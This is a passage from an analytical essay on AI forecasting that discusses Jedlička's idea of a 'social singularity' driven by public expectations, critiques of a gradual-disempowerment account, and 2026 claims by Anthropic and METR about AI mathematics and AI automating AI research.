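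People's reactions to such warnings might matter as much as the technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) distinguishes a technological singularity from a social singularity, a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological one. He argues that the social singularity could come before any technological threshold, or without one ever being reached.

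Jedlička starts from the fact that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage machines. Others, whose income depends on AI companies, may defend the industry. Jedlička imagines two hostile camps, "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than the weavers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. The expectation of a singularity could then prevent one, if enough people acted on it to stop the technology.

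Jedlička uses this to criticise Kulveit and colleagues' account of people slowly losing influence to AI. He says it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that resists it, as though people would watch their own decline without objecting. Industrialisation supports his point, since it led to trade unions, riots and revolutions. But Kulveit and colleagues had considered revolt, and expected governments with AI-assisted police to be able to contain it. The Luddites failed partly because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and a government with machine soldiers would not have to worry about their loyalty.

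Expectations can also speed up the technology. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to become far more capable, and governments that fear a rival's superintelligence may relax their rules. Jedlička accepts that people might accelerate AI or restrain it, and that the break is very hard to predict. This makes his idea hard to test. Almost any sharp change in AI policy could be counted afterwards as a social singularity, and he gives no measure of how sharp the change must be.

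By his own definition, a social singularity begins only when people's expectations become powerful enough to redirect AI's development, deployment or governance, so protest and regulatory delay are not enough. The pauses of 2026 hardly qualify, because the companies were mainly reacting to things that had already happened. Amodei's essay is a better candidate, because he was worried about what AI's growing ability to build its successors would lead to. But if METR is right, his company was still accelerating two months later.

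A social singularity would be a break that happens without superhuman intelligence. Historians would recognise its causes from earlier revolutions, which also surprised most of the people who took part in them. In that respect it would be ordinary unpredictable change, consistent with the continuity view. It also reduces how far ahead people can forecast AI, because a forecaster has to predict both the machines and the public's reaction to the forecast.

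### What the record cannot yet test

The events of 2025 and 2026 are useful evidence about pace, foresight and control, but much weaker evidence about comprehension. AI systems have done impressive things, but people can still follow what they did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began similar work in 2024 with five years of funding.

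If Anthropic's claim holds up, the gain in speed is remarkable. But Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had completed the original proof by 1994, and other mathematicians understand it. Anthropic also says the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, and physicists can study those solutions as they would any others. Nobody has yet produced a result that experts can confirm is correct but could never understand. Redactions currently do more to keep most people outside Anthropic from understanding its research than the intelligence of its models does.

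AI has not replaced AI researchers either. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. If Anthropic's staff had all stopped work in October 2026, its models would probably have kept running without getting much better, as Watt's steam engines would have without engineers. That may change, because Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make such contributions on its own.
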